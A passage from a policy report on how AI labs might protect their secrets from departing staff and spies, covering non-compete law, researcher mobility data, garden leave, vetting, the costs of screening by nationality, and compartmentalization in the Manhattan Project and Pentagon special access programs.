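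By 2011, 21 states had adopted the doctrine and six of them had since abandoned it, according to ScienceBlog's *Your Boss Is Probably Not Losing Sleep Over Your Trade Secrets*. California rejects it, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act leaves the choice to the states, as the law blog Written Description (2018) notes.

### Practice in the four sectors

Hedge funds impose the longest waits before staff can join a rival. Some leading funds make portfolio managers wait 18 months to two years, and analysts about a year, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses*. Many trading signals lose much of their value in that time.

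Whether a drug company can stop its scientists from joining a rival depends heavily on where it is. Genentech, in California, can't hold its scientists to a non-compete. A biotechnology firm in Massachusetts can enforce one for up to a year if it pays the leaver half their salary or they agree on something else in return. No good public count exists of how many drug scientists have signed non-competes. Drug companies probably need them less than hedge funds do, because a rival takes years to bring a copy to market.

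A security clearance doesn't tie a defense engineer to one employer. Engineers promise secrecy to the government for life, so the promise still applies when they move to another contractor. When the government awards a contract to a new company, that company often hires the old contractor's staff, so a strict ban on moving would hurt the government as a customer. A contractor's commercial secrets are more exposed when someone leaves for a competitor, as Chenguang Gong was preparing to do.

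AI labs in California have to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements, deferred pay and lawsuits, which still have some force. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (2024) that a ban on non-competes doesn't leave people free to do whatever they want, and gave the example of an engineer who took documents about Google's self-driving cars. The engineer, Anthony Levandowski, was free to leave and found a start-up, which Uber soon bought, but he later pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets.

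Google DeepMind staff in Britain who work on the Gemini models often face six-month non-competes, and senior researchers can face a year, TechSpot reports. Some spend that time on garden leave with full pay. Google says its contracts are in line with the market and that it uses non-competes selectively. One former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to sign someone who couldn't start sooner.

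### The law in late 2026

About one in five American workers, some 30 million people, has a non-compete, according to Giri, Dang and McKiernan (2024) in *Noncompetes and Their Potential Impact on Trade Secret Cases*. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule banning almost all non-competes. A federal court in Texas found that the FTC had no authority to issue the rule. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals and accept that the rule was void. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objects that the rule would have overridden the laws of all fifty states.

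Congress could still limit non-competes. Two House members, one from each party, reintroduced a bill in September 2026 that would do so except in certain cases, according to Congressman Scott Peters' *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements* (2026). For now, the states set their own rules, which are diverging.

Washington State, home of Microsoft and Amazon, passed a ban in March 2026 that will void existing and future non-competes from June 30, 2027. It joins California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026). The ban also covers agreements that make people repay or forfeit compensation because they took another lawful job, as the law firm Parsons Behle notes. Presumably, employers will still be able to offer shares that vest only if the employee stays,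 but won't be able to take back earned pay because someone joined a rival.

Florida, by contrast, made non-competes easier to enforce in July 2025. Its CHOICE Act requires courts to issue orders enforcing qualifying non-competes of up to four years, according to Morgan Lewis' *Florida’s New CHOICE Act Authorizes Garden Leave* (2025). It also allows garden leave of up to four years on full salary and benefits. Adams writes in *Enhanced Noncompetition Bill Becomes Law in Florida* (2025) that the act covers high earners but not health-care practitioners.

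British courts currently enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest and lasts no longer than necessary. In 2023 the government proposed a three-month cap but never passed it, according to the law firm Blake Morgan. A new working paper in November 2025 offered options including a complete ban and a ban below a salary threshold, possibly £125,140 (Global Workplace Insider, 2025). Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, favored a ban below a threshold and a time limit above it. Most AI researchers at a leading lab would probably earn too much to benefit from a ban below a threshold like that.

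On October 9, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation to stop non-competes from being a barrier to hiring for start-ups. He gave no details of how it would work (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*), and the Budget later that month added little (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*). Banks and hedge funds oppose the plan.

A ban on non-competes alone may not make it easier for many staff to move to a rival. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to respond with more garden leave. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language report *Britain Plans to Scrap Non-Compete Rules*, reports that 20 AI founders signed a letter in September calling for an end to garden leave and long notice periods as well as non-competes. The letter came from Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff.

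### How often do AI researchers change labs?

The most quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks more than 650 million professionals. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

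Assuming people left at a steady rate, these companies lost 11% to 20% of the group each year, and 41% to 64% would stay for four years. SignalFire's later report on engineers in general, *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, puts four-year tenure at 52%, so the labs may not lose people unusually fast. But the two reports cover different groups, and Semafor cautions in *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to judge because the companies are so small and young.

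SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Fortune (2025) reports that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. These ratios don't show how many people moved.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a more recent analysis by the British company Zeki Data, which uses public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these jobs for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. At DeepMind, the number of hires per departure fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

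These ratios compare hires with departures, so they don't measure how likely staff are to leave. If two labs with 1,000 researchers each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22 even though their staff are equally likely to leave. Anthropic's ratio mostly reflects how fast it has grown.

Zeki's figures on where people went are more useful for judging the risk to secrets. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. That means 60% of the leavers went to three direct competitors, even though DeepMind uses non-competes in Britain. The figures don't show how many of these people had signed one, or how long they had to wait before starting their new jobs.

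Competition for a few famous researchers became intense in the summer of 2025, when Meta was staffing its new Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg often made personal offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to the newsletter OODA Loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to match the offers because doing so would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

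In January 2026 several people left Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by a former OpenAI executive, for OpenAI. By August, four of its co-founders had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). One of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI. In June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a day of each other.

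Deferred pay does less to keep people from leaving when labs compete like this. Fortune (2026) reports that Google and Meta have offered researchers large share packages that vest quickly, in some cases letting them sell shares within months. A new employer can also replace the deferred pay a researcher loses by leaving.

### Did free movement help Silicon Valley?

California's ban on non-competes dates from 1872, long before the computer industry existed. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that the ban helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Both regions had strong universities and many electronics firms. But Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so its engineers tended to stay with their employers, while Californian engineers moved between firms and took what they had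 learned with them.

Gilson argues that each Californian firm lost some knowledge to its neighbors and gained some from them, and that the district invented more as a result. No firm would have chosen this alone, because every employer would like to hire freely from others while keeping its own staff, so it took a law that bound them all. Trade secret law still applied, but it restricted movement much less because an employer had to prove that someone had used a particular secret.

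The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on evidence from two regions that also differed in their products, their customers and how their firms were organized. A change of law in Michigan allowed a better test. The state had banned non-competes since 1905, but it repealed the ban in 1985 as part of an antitrust reform, apparently unintentionally.

In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patents to follow inventors before and after the repeal. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. Compared with inventors in other states that did not enforce non-competes, Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers. The effect was larger for people who specialized in narrow technical fields, probably because most jobs that suit a specialist are with competitors.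 The same would be true for many AI researchers.

The study is good evidence that non-competes reduce movement, but it does not measure theft or show that movement made Michigan more inventive. It also misses anyone who changed jobs and never patented again.

Research on the inevitable disclosure doctrine casts some doubt on Gilson's explanation, but not on his conclusion. Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu (2017), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, compared inventors' patents before and after states strengthened employers' legal position, and found that innovation suffered. They found no support for the idea that this happened because fewer inventors moved and combined ideas from different firms. Their results better fit the explanation that inventors who can't easily move have less reason to build a reputation with other employers. A later study that ScienceBlog describes found no significant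 rise in research spending where courts adopted the doctrine, so the extra secrecy doesn't seem to have encouraged firms to invest more in research.

### Is there more theft where people can leave?

Freer movement between rivals could increase theft or reduce it. A new job gives an employee a use for stolen files and an occasion to copy them. But a person who is free to move can sell their skills and may not need the files, and someone stuck with an employer they dislike may become resentful. Shoemaker (2025) argued in the Cornell Law Review that the FTC's ban on noncompete agreements would make it harder for employers to protect their secrets. That could be true even if theft stayed the same, since employers would lose a cheap way of preventing it.

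Nobody appears to have measured directly whether theft rises when people can move more freely. The closest evidence is *Can You Keep a Secret?*, which compares trade secret claims filed in court before and after states banned non-competes for high- or low-wage workers. In the long run claims fell, even though more people changed jobs. Companies still relied on secrecy, and seem to have relied on it more. In states that endorsed inevitable disclosure, both trade secret claims and non-compete claims rose.

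Lawsuits can fall even if theft doesn't. Employers may sue mainly to stop a particular person from joining a rival, and a trade secret claim is less useful for that where judges are reluctant to block the move. Some of the bans also covered only low-paid workers, who rarely have access to secrets such as training methods.

Simple comparisons between states don't help either. From 2000 to 2023, states that ban non-competes had more trade secret cases on average than states that permit them, but Business Law Today's *Trade Secret Disputes in a World Without Noncompetes* shows that the pattern disappears when cases are measured per capita. California's high number of cases is partly due to its large population.

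The individual cases show no clear pattern either. Linwei Ding worked in California, where he could have joined almost any competitor. Sergey Aleynikov and Samarth Agrawal worked in New York, where courts enforce reasonable non-competes. Xanthe Lam and Yu Xue gave documents to other companies for years without changing jobs.

Court cases over theft are very rare compared with job moves. If only 5% of the people in Zeki's data joined a rival each year, about 1,000 people would move annually, while there have been only a handful of public cases at AI companies. Most people who move probably take no files, but they can hardly avoid taking what they know.

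The law lets staff who move to a rival use their general skill, such as a sense of why a training run is failing, but not an unpublished recipe, even one they carry only in memory. Many cases fall between the two, such as the dispute between Jane Street and Millennium.

The evidence that free movement spreads know-how is much stronger than the evidence that it increases theft. The distinction may not matter much to a lab that loses its lead, because five researchers who lawfully explain how they think about a problem could help a competitor more than one who steals a folder.

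### What would garden leave protect?

Suppose rivals will discover a method on their own some months after a researcher leaves. If the researcher says nothing during garden leave, the new employer gains only the time that remains:

| Time until rivals find the method | After 3 months' leave | After 6 months' leave | After 12 months' leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | None | None |
| 9 months | 6 months | 3 months | None |
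| 18 months | 15 months | 12 months | 6 months |

Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, so the first two rows are probably the most realistic for a major AI idea. Three months would leave a rival some benefit, and six months would remove most of it. A year would mainly protect research plans, records of failed experiments and engineering details that nobody else has reason to discover.

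The researcher's general knowledge of the field also goes out of date. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that methods improve sixfold a year. At that rate, the best methods on the day someone leaves would need about 1.6 times as much computing power as current ones after three months, 2.4 times after six and 6 times after twelve. This is the main drawback for the researcher, since a year away could seriously damage a career.

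Google also seems to think in terms of about six months. DeepMind put a six-month embargo on some sensitive generative AI papers, and many of its non-competes also last six months, although the two rules may be unrelated. Zeki's researchers suspect that the tighter publication rules made the lab less attractive to scientists. Long garden leave could have the same effect, because candidates would consider it before joining.

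Garden leave works best when the departing employee is honest. It does not protect against the use of stolen model weights, because someone else can run them during the leave, and it did not stop Agrawal from helping Tower before he started there. But it does give the employer time to cut off access and search the logs before the person starts at a competitor. Three months is enough for that, provided the search goes back to well before the resignation.

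Paid leave would be a substantial cost to the employer, but a rich company could bear it. If a lab has 1,000 researchers, 15% depart each year and each gets six months of paid leave, the lab pays for 75 person-years of leave annually, or about 7.5% of its research payroll. It could reduce this cost by limiting the leave to people who know its most sensitive methods.

In California, a lab probably couldn't force a departing researcher to take garden leave. It could offer six months' pay to stay at home, but the researcher could decline, and a rival in a hurry could easily offer more.

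## Who is hired in each sector, and how well can vetting work?

Public data only partly support the common security concern that AI lab staff are young, unused to secrecy and largely foreign. There is even less evidence that people with these traits are more likely to steal.

### What is known about the workforces

There seems to be no public data comparing the age, tenure and nationality of technical staff across the four sectors. For AI researchers, the usual substitute is data on people who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

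*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes a 2020 Paulson Institute study of 675 researchers who wrote 175 of the AI papers accepted in 2019. The study used the country of each researcher's first degree as a rough proxy for where they came from. Of those at US institutions, 31% had a first degree from the United States and 27% had one from China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the Chinese share at 38% in 2022. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025 and found a Chinese share of roughly 35%, about the same as the American share.

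These figures describe conference authors, many of whom are professors or students, while the leading labs publish less and less. The Economist also looked at 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Those credited include marketing and design staff, so the share among researchers could be higher. According to a leaked staff list, half the researchers at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. None of these numbers measures citizenship, and someone who studied in Beijing 20 years ago may well be an American by now.

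Good data on age are even scarcer. The Economist cites figures showing that about 30% of active AI researchers in the West are students, but these don't show how old the labs' employees are. Tenure at the labs is short partly because the labs are new. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so nobody there can have stayed as long as Xanthe Lam, who had worked at Genentech for about 27 years when she began downloading its documents.

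Trading firms publish almost nothing about their staff. For drug companies, the nearest proxy is a National Science Foundation estimate, covering all industries, that about 43% of American scientists and engineers with doctorates were born abroad. In defense, the law largely determines who can be hired, because only US citizens can get a security clearance, apart from rare exceptions for limited access. But Chung, Mak and Gowadia, the three engineers imprisoned for helping China, were all naturalized citizens.

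### Youth, relatives and visas

Many young researchers come straight from universities, where people build careers by sharing their findings, so they may never have had to keep a secret. They plausibly talk too freely at conferences and parties, but nobody seems to have measured whether they leak more than older colleagues. Training might reduce carelessness, but it does less to prevent deliberate theft. More than half of the 83 offenders in the study by Jaros and colleagues were in the armed forces when they started offending, so they had presumably received plenty of training.

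Long service doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years before he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Robert Hanssen spied on and off for most of his 25-year career at the FBI. Both were born in the United States. These cases don't prove that long-serving employees are riskier than newcomers, since long-serving employees also hold more of the jobs worth exploiting.

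Lyons, a former CIA officer who now helps companies resist espionage, says in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) that China coerces its citizens abroad through legal compulsion, pressure on their families and exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country. In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley made a similar argument in letters to nine AI companies, citing a report that people with family or money in mainland China are particularly vulnerable (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

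Neither the testimony nor the letter gives figures on how often coercion leads to theft. Herbig's study of American spies allows a rough upper limit. Money, divided loyalty and disgruntlement were the main motives in 83% to 88% of her cases, depending on the period, so coercion was the main motive in at most about one in six. But most of the people she studied held clearances, and someone who was coerced might also have taken money and been counted under that motive.

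Even if coercion is common, nationality is a poor measure of exposure to it. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai is easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California.

The argument is weakest on visas. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave. That deadline could make someone desperate enough to accept an offer from abroad, but it could also make them careful to follow every rule, or afraid to tell the security team about a threat. There seems to be no evidence on which effect is largest.

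### Vetting without a clearance

Finance has the most formal vetting system outside government. An American brokerage must fingerprint most of its staff and investigate the character and record of anyone it registers with FINRA, the industry's own regulator. When a registered person leaves, the firm files a form giving the reason, and the next employer must consult that form. British banks hiring for important roles must ask for references that cover the past six years and include any findings of misconduct.

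These checks only work if firms act on what they find. Nick Leeson's application for a British licence failed because he had concealed a court judgment over a debt. Neither he nor Barings mentioned this when he applied for a licence in Singapore. The checks also only find misconduct that someone has already caught, so they miss a trader who is hiding losses for the first time.

Drug companies run ordinary background checks and consult a federal list of people barred from work on drug applications because of past misconduct. The list is meant to protect patients from falsified data and would not have flagged a scientist like Lam.

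The commercial checks that most technology companies use typically cover only criminal records and past jobs, according to Gekker and colleagues. They can't detect contact with a foreign intelligence service or debts that might expose someone to blackmail. They can also fail to establish who the applicant is. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who had passed its background check and four video interviews. The engineer turned out to be a North Korean using an American's stolen identity, and the check had come back clean because the American's record was clean. KnowBe4 noticed when the employee's laptop started loading malicious software.

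### Showing technology to a colleague as an export

Under US export rules, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. This is called a *deemed export*. If a company would need a licence to send the technology to India, it may also need one to explain it to an Indian engineer in its US office. The rule does not apply to green-card holders, refugees or people granted asylum.

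Companies usually manage this with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see what. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a licence application covers one person and includes a resume, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. For weapons technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

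AI models complicate this because they can generate controlled information on request. Someone testing whether a model can help design a weapon might receive controlled data in the answer, and nobody can be sure in advance whether that will happen.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied the rules to whole models, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to release Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off all of them, and its foreign employees lost access too.

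About two weeks later, the department exempted a list of trusted partners, as well as foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On June 30 it withdrew all the controls, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. But the government could impose similar controls on a future model from any lab. Just Security also cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

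The deemed-export rule is poorly targeted against spying because it covers a Canadian on a work visa but not a green-card holder whose brother works for China's security ministry.

### What employers may not ask or do

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race or national origin. A separate immigration law protects citizens, refugees and many green-card holders from discrimination based on citizenship status. That law doesn't protect people on work visas in the same way, so a lab can usually decline to sponsor any visas, but refusing only Chinese applicants would be much harder to defend.

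Both laws make exceptions for some of the government's national-security requirements. A defense contractor can require citizenship for a job that needs a clearance, and the June 12 letter would have given Anthropic a legal reason to keep foreign staff away from two models. A company that goes further than the rules require takes a risk. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks discriminated against non-citizens who were allowed to work.

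In their letter, the senators asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employs and which roles it considers too sensitive for them to hold. A lab that had closed a role to Chinese nationals on its own initiative might admit to discrimination by answering.

Under California law, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character must disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the person obtain a copy of the report. The law allows checks for foreign influence but makes their results hard to keep secret. Lyons overstated this when he told the Senate that the law in effect prevents such checks. He argued that a company shouldn't hand a suspected spy its assessment, and he wants Congress to override the law. Just Security suggests a narrower fix, in which the government would keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation.

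### What the labs did in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI had tightened its vetting by July 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025). Both it and Anthropic have also been hiring growing numbers of specialists in *counterintelligence*, the work of detecting and stopping spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives counts that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs:

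| Hires for counterintelligence work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Their number began rising before OpenAI found the recorder that led to Alfozan's arrest, though the arrest may have sped up the increase. The companies were growing fast, so the numbers don't show how much the share of staff working to catch spies has grown, or whether those staff have caught anyone.

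*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's recruits from US intelligence work on "internal risk", which means watching its own staff. In the filing for its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on people after they join. Companies list anything that might go wrong in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the statement about false identities describes something that had already happened. Anthropic did not say how many such applicants there had been or whether it had hired any.

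A false identity is easier to screen for than a divided loyalty, because whether someone is who they claim to be has a definite answer. A lab can insist on meeting each new employee in person and checking their documents, and few honest people would fail those checks.

Several proposals would go much further and copy parts of the clearance system:

- *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes five levels of vetting, which depend on what a person can reach. The lowest involves baseline checks, and the top two add interviews with the employee and their references. It calls this the best approximation of a clearance that a private company can manage, and says labs may need the government's help to stop the most capable spies.
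- Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending real clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles or running selected parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.
- A presidential memorandum from June 2026 tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. The help on offer includes personnel vetting, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

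Of these, government help would change vetting the most, because an agency can search intelligence files that a lab can't. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked enhanced checks only tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of their ten most important priorities.

Vetting burdens staff as well as the budget. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that clearance vetting can involve questions about sexual preferences and drug habits, and can require staff to get permission to attend conferences abroad. A researcher may instead accept an offer from a lab that asks none of this. Foreign agents are also hard to catch, even with world-class personnel security, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

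### Why a good screen produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of whom intend to steal from it. Its screening flags 80% of would-be thieves and wrongly flags 5% of honest staff. Both rates are probably optimistic for a test of future disloyalty.

- Bad actors flagged: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- Honest staff flagged: 4,995 × 0.05 ≈ 250

A flagged person therefore has a 4 in 254 chance of being a bad actor, or about 1.6%. Honest people outnumber bad actors by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of honest staff.

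| Test | Bad actors flagged | Honest staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen | 4 | About 250 | 1.6% |
| The screen, then a second one with the same error rates | About 3 | About 12 | 20% |
| Foreign nationality | 4 | 1,496 | 0.3% |

The second row assumes the two screens make mistakes independently. In practice, both might flag the same honest person for visiting family abroad, which would make the result worse than shown. The third row assumes that 1,500 of the staff are foreign and that four of the five bad actors are among them, which is more than the evidence justifies. Even so, screening by nationality performs about six times worse than the first screen, and it would miss the fifth bad actor.

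The first screen is still a reasonable guide to where investigators should look, because someone it flags is 16 times more likely than the average employee to be a bad actor. If each case took a week, 250 cases would keep five investigators busy for a year, which is manageable for a lab that hires 33 counterintelligence staff. The damage depends on what happens to the people flagged. A few discreet questions about a trip do little harm, but if the lab dismissed everyone on the list, it would lose about 62 honest employees for each bad actor, and some of those employees would then have 60 days to leave the country.

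Nobody knows the true number of bad actors, which could be zero or 50. A lab that runs such a screen for years without finding anyone can't tell whether it has no spies or the screen is missing them.

### Screening by origin

The US government has already tried focusing on one country. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a program to prosecute trade secret theft and espionage that benefited China. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding grants or jobs in China. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, but that figure understates the department's success because others were awaiting trial or out of reach abroad.

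Some of the academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT the following January. Prosecutors had also dropped charges against the two Eli Lilly scientists years earlier, so the problem predated the program. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, Andrew Kim (2018) studied Economic Espionage Act cases from 1997 to 2015 and found that prosecutors never proved spying or another serious crime against about one in five defendants with Asian names, compared with about one in nine with Western names.

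The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no sign that bias drove the prosecutions. But he said that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception that the department applied lower standards when prosecuting people with ties to China. He also said the threat from the Chinese government was real and that the department would keep working to counter it.

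The program did have successes, including the conviction of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to get jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation. The FBI caught Xu with the help of the Chinese-born engineer he was trying to recruit. If a company treats its Chinese-born employees as suspects, they may not report it when a foreign intelligence service tries to recruit them.

It may also lose them. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. But of the 100 Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors at US institutions in 2019 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. The ten who left for Chinese institutions included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3.

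The bigger change is among people who never come or who leave after their studies. According to The Economist, 68% of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree had remained in China in 2025, up from about a third in 2019. Among those who earned graduate degrees abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% to 28%. Suspicion may be one reason, but Chinese labs have also become much better places to work, and the Chinese government pays well.

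Security officials and their allies reply that China made origin matter. Its security ministry targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, according to the report the senators cited, so a lab that ignored foreign ties altogether would be ignoring how its opponent recruits. But Lyons says any response must target the party-state and not the Chinese people, whom he calls its first victims. He wants protection and immigration benefits for people who report coercion. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith told a House committee in 2026 that security should look at privileged access, conduct and undisclosed affiliations.

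Charles Lieber's case supports that approach. Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard, hid his paid work for a Chinese university, and a jury convicted him in 2021 of lying about it. Screeners might have flagged him if they had checked his outside income, but not if they had checked only his origin.

Still, even if a check on foreign contacts leaves out nationality, most of the false alarms will fall on immigrants, because they have more relatives abroad and travel there more often. Just Security proposes matching the scrutiny to the job. Most staff would need only basic checks, and the most intrusive would apply to the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards, wherever they were born. This limits how many people a mistake can hurt, but it requires a lab to know exactly who has that access.

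## How much of the secret does each sector let its staff see?

A spy who gets past vetting can steal only what the job gives them access to. *Need-to-know* is the rule that people see only the information their task requires. *Compartmentalization* divides secret work into parts so that few people can see the whole. Secret weapons programs apply both strictly, while banks and drug companies apply them to some of their work. AI labs have tightened access mainly in the last few years.

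### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during World War II, is still the model case for limiting what staff know. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes its rules. Employees got only the information they needed for their jobs and worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers split up factory blueprints so that each reader would learn as little as possible about the project. They told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and divided orders for raw materials among several firms. At the plant that separated uranium with giant magnets, staff received a plausible but misleading account of the process and the product.

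According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, was the only person who knew all of it, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. In June 1943 he met Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, to settle what their scientists could tell each other. Their agreement listed permitted and forbidden subjects, named the people who could exchange information, and set out how they should do it. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

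The rules were looser inside Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* explains that senior scientists wore white badges, which let them attend Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress and main problems. Workers with red or blue badges knew much less. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes Oppenheimer's 1943 policy as an attempted compromise between Groves's rules and the total exchange of information that most of the scientists preferred.

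Participants in the Manhattan Project disagreed about whether secrecy slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartments had kept scientists from realizing they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that they "could have had it eighteen months earlier". Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to working with three hands tied behind his back. Groves thought compartments made people more efficient because they had to "stick to their knitting".

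Groves was defending his own policy, and Szilard had reason to resent him. In 1942 Groves had drafted a letter proposing to intern Szilard as an enemy alien, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history page. James Franck may be a better witness. In September 1945 he said the policy had wasted talent and "precious time", but he conceded that the Army had been right to be unrelenting. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists still designed and built the weapons in less than three years. Compartments evidently did not prevent very fast work, though it might have gone faster without them.

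The wartime atomic bomb project also had a mixed security record. Counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. The agents found no German or Japanese spying.

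Soviet spies had their greatest success at Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, took secrets. The Manhattan Project's security agents did not learn of the spying until after the war. Los Alamos held the most valuable information, so spies would have wanted to be there whatever its rules. Compartments do little to stop someone like Fuchs, whose job was at the center of the project.

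### Special access programs

The Pentagon's strictest modern compartments are *special access programs*, which add controls beyond those for ordinary classified information (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). An old U.S. Army regulation, *AR 380-5 Chapter XII Special Access Programs*, allowed such a program only if normal controls could not limit access enough and reasonably few people needed access.

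The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) requires someone who already has access to a program to nominate each newcomer and explain in writing why the newcomer's work requires access. Officials can set a quota of positions for each organization, and security and computer staff count toward it. Counting computer staff matters because a system administrator can sometimes reach more of a program's files than its engineers can.

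People also lose access when they no longer need it. Anyone sent elsewhere for more than 180 days loses access unless the new posting still requires it. People with access must update a security questionnaire every year and may have to take a polygraph. Anyone who refuses loses access immediately.

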